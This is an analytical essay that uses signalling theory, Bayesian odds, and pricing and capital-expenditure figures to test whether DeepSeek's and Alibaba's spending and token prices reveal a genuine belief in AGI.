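# What Chinese AI companies' spending and prices show about their belief in AGI

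## What can a company's spending or prices reveal about its belief in AGI?

Several leaders of Chinese AI companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it more than most. DeepSeek is a research laboratory in Hangzhou that drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its model R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ties its low prices to an AGI mission. He also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work. Alibaba is the e-commerce group that owns China's largest cloud-computing business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), forecasts artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people in most intellectual work, including the work of improving itself. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has warned of a bubble in data-centre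 construction.

A company risks almost no money by making statements like Liang's and Wu's. Its spending and prices look like firmer evidence, because it loses money if it is wrong about AGI. How much firmer depends on whether a company with no belief in AGI would have spent and charged the same.

The spending is mostly capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, servers and chips. The heaviest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which in the United States are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The token price is what a developer pays per million tokens (pieces of text) that a model reads or writes through its API, the interface programs use to call the model. Some companies, including DeepSeek, also release open weights, meaning that they publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run it without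 paying the company that made it.

Speakers define AGI differently, and the same speaker's definition may change. In early 2025 Wu described it as able to perform "more than 80% of human capabilities" and pointed out that wages make up half of world GDP, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a newsletter essay on whether China is racing towards AGI. By September 2025 he was describing it as "human-level general cognitive abilities", with ASI as a later stage "capable of self-iterative evolution", as quoted in AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, says Chinese laboratories usually define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company may have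 no view of its own. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that such statements often reflect personal opinion, with no shared definition inside the firm, and Wu and Tsai, who lead the same company, are a reason to take that caution seriously.

### Possible, near, profitable

A person who "believes in AGI" may believe that it is possible, that it is near, or that their company will profit from it. Writers often treat these as one belief. ChinaTalk, for example, defines the slang term "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI surpassing people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible and likely within years rather than decades, and adds that this belief justifies large-scale investment. A company can act on one of these beliefs without holding the others.

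If a company pays researchers to work on open problems with no product in view, its leaders presumably think AGI is possible. They need not think it is near, and their patience may even suggest they think it is far off. Liang looks like an example. According to minutes leaked in July 2026, he told investors in a four-hour meeting that most of DeepSeek's resources would go into what he calls the "main quest" of AGI, and admitted that his team does not yet know the path. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which goes through the minutes, remarks that he does not sound like someone racing against time.

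A cloud company that orders servers has to earn the money back before the servers wear out or become outdated, so the order is decent evidence that it expects paying customers soon. But those customers may want only the chatbots and coding tools that already exist, in which case the order isn't evidence that the company believes in AGI.

Low spending is ambiguous too. A company's leader could think AGI is possible and near but still spend little, because they expect a richer rival to get there first or expect competition to push the price of AI so low that its makers earn no profit.

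### Cheap talk, costly signals and a test

Economists have a theory of when an action reveals what the person taking it privately knows. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in another is worth 2. An amount of education y costs a worker in the first group y, counting effort as well as money, and a worker in the second group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so education then sorts the two groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody in the example more productive.

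The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An expensive action is therefore a costly signal of a belief only if it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold that belief.

Spence's account needs one adjustment for data centres, because a server costs a believer and a sceptic the same cash. They differ in the return they expect, and so in the loss they think they are risking. The rest of the account applies well. Spence's job applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, since they may simply want the wage, just as a company may simply want the data centre. A signal can also be informative about one ability and not another, so a purchase can be good evidence that a company expects customers but poor evidence that it expects AGI. Spence also distinguished signals,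 which people can choose, from "indices", such as age, which they cannot. A Chinese company's access to the best American chips is closer to an index because US export controls limit it, so low capex in China is only partly a choice.

By contrast, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

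A chief executive who sells cloud computing resembles the second Sally. He gains if customers and investors expect enormous demand for AI, whether or not he expects it himself. Irene Zhang, an editor of ChinaTalk, made a similar point about Wu in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, calling his account of AGI and ASI a vision "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Wu's speeches therefore deserve little weight, though this does not show that he is insincere. An announced investment plan deserves somewhat more weight than a speech, but less than money already spent, because the company can still cut the plan.

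Spence's condition leads to a general test. An action is evidence of a belief only so far as a believer is likelier to take it than a non-believer. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts this as:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. An observer's prior odds are the odds before learning of the action, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a believer takes the action divided by the probability that a non-believer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data".

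Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's leaders believe AGI is near. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The company then builds a large data centre. In its position, 90% of companies whose leaders believe AGI is near would do the same, as would 75% of other companies. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. This raises the odds to about 0.51 and the probability to about 34%, so the observer has learned very little.

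Suppose instead that the company sells a profitable business to pay for one huge training run, and that 60% of believers and 10% of non-believers would do the same. The ratio is then 6, the odds rise to about 2.57, and the probability goes from 30% to about 72%. Fewer believers would go this far, but the action is much stronger evidence because so few non-believers would. The amount of money matters only because it affects those two percentages.

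The same arithmetic applies when a company doesn't build. In the first example, 10% of believers and 25% of non-believers would decline to build, a ratio of 0.4, so a company that declines lowers the probability that it is a believer from 30% to about 15%. A chip shortage that stopped believers and non-believers alike would push the ratio back towards 1 and leave the probability near 30%. Nobody can measure these percentages for a real company, but the formula is still useful because applying it requires asking what a non-believer would have done.

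### Other reasons to spend heavily or charge little

Demand for cloud computing is the most obvious explanation for heavy capital spending other than belief in AGI. Customers rent computing power, and a provider that runs short of servers loses them to a competitor that has enough. A company may also match a competitor's building programme to keep its customers, even if its leaders suspect that both companies are building too much.

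State policy also encourages companies to spend on AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a system in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to apply breakthroughs at scale. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, though ChinaTalk notes that the money will also go to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Managers whose companies' shares rise on AI news also have a motive to produce more of it, and Fortune (2026) credits the AI boom with rescuing China's big technology companies after years of regulatory trouble.

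Low prices also have ordinary explanations. One is that more efficient engineering lowers costs. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency because they are short of chips and capital. His testimony (Chan, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A company whose costs fall this way can cut its prices without giving up profit.

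A company may also set low prices to win developers. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese companies give models away to build up software and users around them, then charge for integration and support. In a price war, each seller has to match the lowest price or lose business, whatever its leaders think about AGI. Customers may also refuse to pay more. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China. A low price is a costly signal only when the seller gives up money it could have kept, and even then the seller may be trying to gain market share.

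### Do Chinese companies pursue AGI or mainly applications?

Analysts disagree about this, partly because some write about the government, some about the whole industry and some about particular companies.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a US-China race to AGI misleading and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Chan similarly told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and schools, and that the industry as a whole competes on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. As evidence, he cited national programmes such as "AI Plus" and the difference in planned investment, which was about $53 billion over three years for Alibaba and about $650 billion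 in 2026 alone for the four US hyperscalers.

Chan grants, though, that DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two companies that matter most here, talk about trying to achieve AGI. *Full Stack*, a June 2025 report by Chan, Smith and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation, likewise found that policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI but that some companies, including DeepSeek, were. In his newsletter, High Capacity, Chan finds it puzzling that private-sector leaders discuss AGI so openly when officials do not. These are all one analyst's views, so their agreement adds little. Alibaba's own products provide some evidence for the applications reading. MERICS, a German institute for China studies, records in its tracker *Artificial Intelligence* that Alibaba began letting people shop through its Qwen app in January 2026, and interprets this as a move from chatbots towards everyday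 services.

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and applications together and that AGI has become an explicit policy goal. He relies on the national AI plan of 2017, measures that the city of Beijing adopted in 2023, a Shanghai programme of April 2025 and the State Council's "AI+" plan that August. His argument depends heavily on how the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is translated. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", and ChinaTalk points to a *People's Daily* article that explained it in roughly that sense after the Politburo used it in 2023. The industry ministry's "AGI" projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips. Johnson also treats Wu's forecast of ASI as a sign of what the Party-state thinks, but the speech is weak evidence of that because Wu heads a company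 that sells cloud services.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) also holds that China is pursuing AGI and applications at once, by several routes. One is "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines and learns from it. CSET cites leading Chinese scientists who think this is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. Chan treats the race to build these robots as separate from the race to AGI. A company that builds robots because it expects AGI would spend similarly to one that builds them to sell to factories, so spending on robots is weak evidence of a belief in AGI. Liang expects robotics to follow once AI can improve itself.

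The two camps agree on most of the facts about the companies themselves. Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, traces his company's origins to a question he began asking in 2019, well before ChatGPT, about whether machines could think even a little like people. But Robin Li of the search company Baidu has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, using arguments from early 2025. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, above all on government policy, but accepted that founders such as Liang and Yang do dream of AGI.

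The sceptic in that debate infers belief in AGI directly from spending. By one estimate, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, but they sat in small, scattered clusters, and no investor was gathering them into one place. The sceptic concludes that the real bottleneck is belief. The believer answers that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could get the advanced chips that US export controls deny them. The sceptic's inference is strong only if a Chinese company that thought AGI was near could have obtained enough chips and money to build such a cluster.

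## Do DeepSeek's low prices follow from its AGI mission?

Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public. Outsiders have learned about his reasons for charging so little mostly from two interviews with Waves, a Chinese business publication, and leaked minutes of his meeting with investors.

The journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽) conducted both interviews. The first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), appeared in May 2023, just after High-Flyer named its new laboratory DeepSeek and announced that it would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence". Liang said he probably could not find a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He hoped that even a small app would be able to use large models cheaply, and that a few companies would not monopolise them. DeepSeek had no model to sell yet, so stating this hope did not commit him to anything.

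Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, after DeepSeek had released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The big Chinese technology companies had rushed to cut their own prices. Liang said DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs. He had not meant to start a price war and was surprised that people cared so much about price. The costs were low because DeepSeek's researchers had redesigned parts of the model. One change, multi-head latent attention, cut memory use to 5–13% of what the usual design needs.

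Liang said that a company that only wants to build applications can copy an existing design such as Meta's Llama, but one that wants AGI and has limited resources has to look for better designs. The designs DeepSeek found happened to be cheap to run. So the mission helps explain why DeepSeek's costs fell, but not why it passed the savings on to customers. Liang gave a separate reason for that, which was that AI should be affordable to everyone. A person can believe this without expecting AGI.

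### The ten-month rule

Liang gave investors a more exact pricing rule on 20 May 2026, if the leaked transcript is accurate. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026). The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a long Chinese version, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), and warns that speech-recognition software produced it and that names and numbers may be wrong. The versions also differ on what comes after continual learning, which is robots in Huxiu's summary and "general intelligence" in the English translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology.

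Under this rule, DeepSeek sets its token prices so that a batch of servers bought at the market price would earn back its cost in ten months. A server that costs 100 would then bring in 10 a month. If that income held steady, the server would bring in 360 over three years and 600 over five, before electricity and other running costs. Someone at the meeting objected that this was too much profit, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

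If token prices keep falling, DeepSeek would earn less under the rule than it first appears. A server whose income halved every year would bring in 120, then 60, then 30, for a three-year total of 210, which is still twice what the server cost.

DeepSeek's reported margins fit the rule. If hardware pays for itself in ten months and earns income at the same rate for five years, about 83% of that income is left after paying for the hardware. Zhang (张) reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that the gross margin on API sales (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The match may be partly luck, since direct costs include more than hardware. In February 2025 DeepSeek had published figures that imply a higher margin of about 84.5%, based on theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day and a profit of 545% of cost.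 ChinaTalk treats this as money earned, but DeepSeek had priced every token at the rate for its R1 model, although it gave many away through its free chat app and sold others for less.

DeepSeek's prices are well above the cost of its hardware, which doesn't match the "small profit margin above costs" that Liang described in 2024. By not charging more, DeepSeek gives up extra profit. Liang told the investors that customers would buy almost as many tokens at twice the price, which would nearly double revenue.

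That would make the low price a real but small sacrifice. DeepSeek's revenue from January to July 2026 was about 475 million yuan, according to *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考*, a column on a financial website (Cainengquan 财能圈, 2026). Doubling every price would have brought in at most another 475 million. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in June, raised about 50 billion yuan, more than a hundred times that amount.

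### Restraint as a route to AGI

Liang calls the policy "restraint" and argues that it makes AGI more likely. He says AI might eventually account for a tenth of GDP, and that no company could keep that much for itself. One that tried would meet resistance, so a company does better to limit its share from the start. He says he has no doubt that AGI will be enormously valuable, so he cares more about the chance of reaching it than about DeepSeek's market share.

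Put as a condition, restraint pays if:

gain in probability × value of AGI to DeepSeek > profit forgone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepSeek forgoes $500 million a year until AGI arrives, that AGI would then be worth $500 billion to it, and that it discounts future money at 10% a year. If AGI is two years away, forgoing the money is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AGI is twenty years away, the threshold is about 5.7 points, which is a lot to expect from low prices. But if AGI would be worth $5 trillion, the twenty-year threshold drops to about 0.6 points. A founder who expects a large enough payoff could therefore follow Liang's reasoning without thinking that AGI is near.

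The hardest part to believe is that low prices make AGI more likely. Liang argues that they help mainly by raising morale. He said DeepSeek at first priced one model high because it feared too much demand, and the team was unhappy. When it cut the price to a quarter of that, people cheered in the company chat. He treats a stable team as the one interest he won't compromise on, so the discount works a little like extra pay for researchers who could earn more elsewhere. As evidence that restraint works, he points to how far DeepSeek has come with little money and people he calls ordinary. This is only one case, and clever engineering explains it at least as well. Higher prices would also have paid for more chips and staff, which presumably raise the chance of AGI too.

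Liang's roadmap has no dates. DeepSeek has finished chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps, and is now working on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Next come continual learning, in which models keep learning after their initial training, then models that improve their successors, and finally robots. In 2024 Liang told Yu that AGI could take "two, five, or ten years" and would come within his lifetime. Asked in 2026 when continual learning would break through, he gave no timing and said that nobody had found a method that works. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though progress could speed up as AI helps with the research. He hopes AGI will be able to build the next version of itself, an ability that Alibaba's Eddie Wu attributes to ASI.

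He also said that this exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. If so, DeepSeek's budget is weak evidence of how seriously he takes the step he considers most important.

### The price rise of August 2026

DeepSeek launched its flagship, V4 Pro, in April 2026. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) dates the model's permanent 75% price cut to 22 May. At the end of June, DeepSeek told customers that it would soon charge double during Beijing working hours (Jiang, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, 2026). Before that plan took effect, DeepSeek replaced it with a far steeper one. *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (Liu 刘, 2026) compares the new rates with the old ones. *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* (Hualong 华龙网, 2026) gives the most recent figure and describes a new display of costs in the chat app.

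| Date | Model | Output price, yuan per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | 1 (input and output not separated) | Yu |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro, preview | 24 | Cainengquan |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro, after the permanent cut | 6 | Cainengquan |
| June 2026 | V4 Pro, planned | 12 at peak, 6 off-peak | Jiang |
| 17 August 2026 | V4 Pro | 27 at peak, 13.5 off-peak | Liu |
| 27 November 2026 | Chat app's model, not named | 8 off-peak | Hualong |

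Input prices rose too. The price for text that DeepSeek's servers have recently processed and stored went from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 at peak. This twelvefold increase matters to anyone running agents, which reread the same material repeatedly. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page of 8 September gives V4 Pro output prices of $3.96 at peak, which applies only on weekdays, and $1.98 otherwise. That is still much cheaper than the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5, as Rai notes in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

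The new prices are hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. If servers paid for themselves in ten months when output cost 6 yuan, they would do so in roughly two to four and a half months at the August rates, assuming steady use. Either the cost of serving V4 Pro had jumped or DeepSeek had stopped following the rule. DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". In May Liang had described forgoing this money as part of the company's vision, but by August the company was collecting it.

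The price rise also tested Liang's claim about demand. DeepSeek's annualized revenue rose from under $500 million to $1 billion within a few months, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Zhang reports that Liang told investors no customers had left, though Liang was asking them for money at the time. The doubling alone does not prove him right. If the average price tripled and revenue exactly doubled, customers bought a third fewer tokens, which is more than a slight response, although DeepSeek would still have been much better off financially.

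But DeepSeek also released a finished V4 Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September, and The Information attributes the revenue growth to the models' continued popularity as well as the higher prices. At $1 billion a year, DeepSeek takes in more in one month than it reportedly did from January to July. Zhang says prices rose to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level, which could not explain that growth without a large increase in use. So there is no sign that higher prices drove away many customers, but these figures don't show how many more tokens DeepSeek would have sold at the old prices.

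DeepSeek's AGI mission could explain its price rise as easily as its earlier cuts. Zhang says the company uses over 70% of its computing power to train new models, and a higher price limits customer demand, which leaves more machines for training. A company that believes in AGI might cut prices to keep researchers happy or raise them to free up servers, so neither move is much evidence of that belief.

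### Rivals cut prices too

ByteDance was the first large company to match the price of DeepSeek's V2 in 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. ByteDance and Tencent also followed DeepSeek's price cut of May 2026. Baidu is the most telling case because it cut prices even though its leader, Robin Li, is sceptical about AGI. Since companies with and without Liang's mission both cut prices, DeepSeek's low prices are little evidence that the mission caused them.

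DeepSeek cut its prices first both times, while its rivals cut theirs to avoid losing customers, so DeepSeek's cuts are somewhat better evidence of its beliefs. But the company with the lowest costs is the most likely to start a price war whatever its leaders believe, and Liang himself puts Alibaba's and Tencent's costs at several times DeepSeek's. He also thinks the big companies lost money by matching V2's price. If he is right, they gave up more on each token than DeepSeek did, and for ordinary commercial reasons.

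### Stronger evidence than prices

Liang put about 20 billion yuan (roughly $2.8 billion) of his own money into the first funding round. This was 40% of the round and about a sixth of his estimated wealth beforehand. He is unlikely to have risked so much on a company he expected to fail. But *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the investment also protected his control, and it soon looked profitable. The first round valued DeepSeek at about $50 billion. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that within weeks the company was seeking a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, or about $70 billion. Liang also told investors that API sales alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped, so an investor could buy shares without believing in AGI.

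An older purchase is better evidence. In 2021, before ChatGPT created a market for large models, High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang told Yu in 2023 that a few chips would have been enough if the firm had only wanted to trade, and that it bought the cluster out of curiosity about the limits of AI. Few hedge funds would have bought so many chips without some conviction about AI. Liang proposed a similar test in the same interview, saying that believers in AI buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts, while speculators rent for short periods. Still, the cluster shows a belief in the power of large-scale computing more clearly than a belief in AGI.

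DeepSeek gives up more revenue by devoting so much of its computing power to training than by keeping its prices low. If less than 30% of its machines bring in $1 billion a year, the rest could in principle bring in more than $2 billion, provided customers wanted that many tokens. A company that expected AI to stay roughly as it is would move some of those machines to paying work. But a company would also keep training if it merely expected next year's model to outsell this year's, so this too is only moderate evidence that DeepSeek believes in AGI.

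DeepSeek has also passed up consumer revenue. Its chat app had about 130 million monthly users in June 2026 but no subscription or advertising. Liang said DeepSeek could have spent heavily to compete with ByteDance for the many users who arrived after R1, but he compared this to gathering sesame seeds when there was a watermelon further on. DeepSeek probably gave up less revenue than it seems. Cainengquan argues that the first Chinese app to charge for ordinary chat would lose its users to free rivals, and DeepSeek's monthly users had already fallen 20% in a year.

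Open weights are even weaker evidence, because Liang told Yu in 2024 that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its models and papers. In 2026, according to Huxiu's summary, he said DeepSeek's prices were already too low for other companies to profit from running its models. Low prices therefore protect DeepSeek's business even though it gives its models away.

In 2024, Liang had no plans to raise money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in its second round in October 2026, partly from state-backed institutions. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) had put the target at about 100 billion yuan, for training, computing power and hiring. Any fast-growing AI company preparing to list its shares would want all of these, as would a laboratory pursuing AGI. The new shareholders may also be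 less willing than Liang to forgo profit.

DeepSeek is charging for more than it used to, though not consistently. Developers pay for its standalone search services, but on 18 November it dropped the separate fee for searches that a model makes by itself, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek drops separate fees for model-triggered web searches* (2026). The same month it restricted free users because it lacked computing power, as Yicai Global reported in *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. The chat app was still free on 27 November but now showed users what each exchange would have cost, which people in the industry took as preparation for a paid version. A subscription would be weak evidence against Liang's sincerity, since a laboratory that needs its machines for training has good reason to charge for chat.

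## Does Alibaba spend as if superintelligence were coming?

Alibaba spends far more on AI than DeepSeek does. It is also a listed company that publishes quarterly accounts, so anyone can compare Eddie Wu's forecasts with how the company uses its money.

On an earnings call on 20 February 2025, Wu told investors that AGI had become Alibaba's main goal. He justified this commercially by pointing to the half of world GDP that goes on wages. Four days later, Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Rao (饶, 2026) notes in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that this was more than Alibaba had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years.

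### Tsai's bubble warning

On 25 March 2025, a month after the pledge, Joe Tsai told the HSBC Global Investment Summit in Hong Kong that he was beginning to see a kind of bubble in data-centre construction. He worried that people were building "on spec", before they had customers, and that funds were raising large sums for such projects. The amounts under discussion in the United States also astonished him, including the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate that January. He doubted that so much was necessary and thought people were investing ahead of the demand they could see.

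Tsai was complaining about customers and financing, so his remarks fit doubts about whether US-style building would earn its money back better than doubts about AGI. They could also be read as doubt about AGI, because someone who expected AI to do most human work soon would expect demand to fill almost any data centre and would worry less about empty ones. But a developer who borrows to build can go bankrupt before that demand arrives. Alibaba already had a cloud business with paying customers, so Tsai could criticise speculative builders and still support his own company's plan.

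Tsai also had an interest in the matter, because Alibaba's pledge was about a tenth of the Stargate figure and looks more sensible if the larger sum is excessive. In later talks that year, he said that whoever adopts AI fastest would win the AI race, regardless of who has the strongest model. That suggests he sees AI mainly as a product to use and sell. His warning is some evidence that he does not expect AGI soon, but hardly any evidence about whether he thinks it is possible. He was still chairman in August 2026, when Alibaba reported that its quarterly capex had risen 75% in a year.

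### Wu's stages towards superintelligence

Wu set out his view most fully in September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. He said AGI was certain to come but was only a starting point, and that the goal was ASI. He described three stages. In the first, models learn general reasoning from what people have written. In the second, which is where he placed the industry in 2025, they learn to act by using tools and writing code. In the third, they learn directly from the physical world, improve themselves and surpass people.

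He gave no date for ASI, but he said that by 2032 Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, which is fast but not unusual for a cloud company. He also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan.

That November, TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025) reported that Wu dismissed talk of a bubble because he expected AI resources to remain scarce. Alibaba said the 380 billion might now be small compared with customer demand. Neither Wu's argument nor Tsai's depends on ASI, but Alibaba's claim does answer Tsai's worry, because a data centre with customers waiting is not speculative.

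By the Apsara conference of September 2026, Wu was talking more about selling intelligence. He said that machines were becoming the main thinkers and that intelligence was becoming a commodity produced at scale (Zhejiang Daily 浙江日报, *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”*, 2026). He estimated that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as people and will one day do more than 1,000 times as much (Li 李, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, 2026). That implies growth of more than 30,000-fold, for which he again gave no date.

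Wu compared AI to electricity, which needed power stations and a grid whatever appliances people later invented. He admitted that the defining product of the new era had not yet appeared, and suggested that AI coding might be an early equivalent of the light bulb, as Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for building data centres, whether one expects superintelligence or only a useful tool.

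Alibaba does fund the kind of research that a company aiming at ASI would fund. Li describes how its model Qwen3.8-Max spent more than a month designing experiments, building training data and correcting its own weaknesses without human involvement. It completed 33 useful rounds, which, together with other techniques, raised its score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis from 40 to 45. This is an early form of the last stage in Wu's 2025 speech. Alibaba also plans Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters to advance "towards ASI". But the self-improvement work would also be useful to a company that wanted only cheaper cloud services. The same model rewrote the software for running a new Qwen model on an unfamiliar Alibaba chip and nearly doubled its output.

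### What Alibaba spent

The table shows the group's capex and free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) for the six quarters since the pledge. Most figures come from company filings, including Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). The latest quarter's capex comes from Eastmoney (东方财富网), in *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Capex for January to March 2026 is about 27 billion yuan, calculated by subtracting the other five quarters from the six-quarter total of just over 244 billion in Wang (王, 2026), *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*.

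| Quarter | Capex, billion yuan | Free cash flow, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| October–December 2025 | 29.0 | 11.3 |
| January–March 2026 | about 27 | about −17 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Total | about 244 | about −126 |

By the end of September 2026, Alibaba had spent about 64% of the 380 billion yuan in half the planned time. If it keeps spending at the latest quarter's rate, it will pass 380 billion between April and June 2027, roughly nine months early. Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) says that Alibaba spent half of the 380 billion "this year", but the filings show that this took five quarters.

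The comparison is approximate because group capex can include warehouses and offices, while the pledge covers only cloud and AI infrastructure. The difference is probably small. Alibaba's finance chief said AI and cloud capex was about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025, an average of 30 billion a quarter. Group capex was 38.7 billion and 31.5 billion yuan in the last two of those quarters.

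The timing of Alibaba's spending does not follow Wu's speeches. Capex fell in each of the three quarters after the first, so Alibaba spent less in the six months after he named ASI as the goal than in the six months before. Capex then more than doubled in the spring of 2026. Alibaba attributed the rise from a year earlier to customer demand, irregular purchasing cycles, higher prices for chip components and a need for more ordinary processors to run AI agents. Because prices were higher, some of the extra money bought no extra computing power. And because purchasing is irregular, any single quarter is poor evidence, including those when spending fell.

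Alibaba's spending on food delivery makes it harder to take Wu's ASI speech literally. In the quarter when he gave it, the company was competing with rivals by subsidizing one-hour delivery of meals and groceries. Wang puts the cost at 35 billion yuan in one passage and 30 billion in another. Alibaba's accounts support a figure of this size, since they show that quarterly sales and marketing expenses rose from 32.5 billion yuan to 66.5 billion in a year, mostly because of its Chinese e-commerce business. Wang's higher estimate exceeds Alibaba's capex that quarter, which was 31.5 billion yuan. The company also paid 33.3 billion yuan in dividends in the same quarter.

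Alibaba's spending on delivery is only weak evidence that it doubted ASI was close. A company convinced that ASI was close and that computing power would decide who profited might have put more of this money into servers. But Alibaba needed its shopping business to pay for AI, so defending that business also helped fund AI. It also had 560 billion yuan of cash and other liquid investments at the end of 2025, enough to pay for both. Something other than a shortage of cash was therefore keeping capex down, and it may have been the supply of chips as easily as a lack of conviction. Wang estimates that Alibaba had cut its spending on delivery to around 10 billion yuan by the September quarter of 2026.

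The recent spending is a bigger commitment. In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba's operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan in cash, and its capex was almost three times that. In August it sold about HK$80 billion of new shares (roughly 70 billion yuan) to pay for AI, mainly infrastructure. The sale raised less than the free cash flow Alibaba lost in the June and September quarters together.

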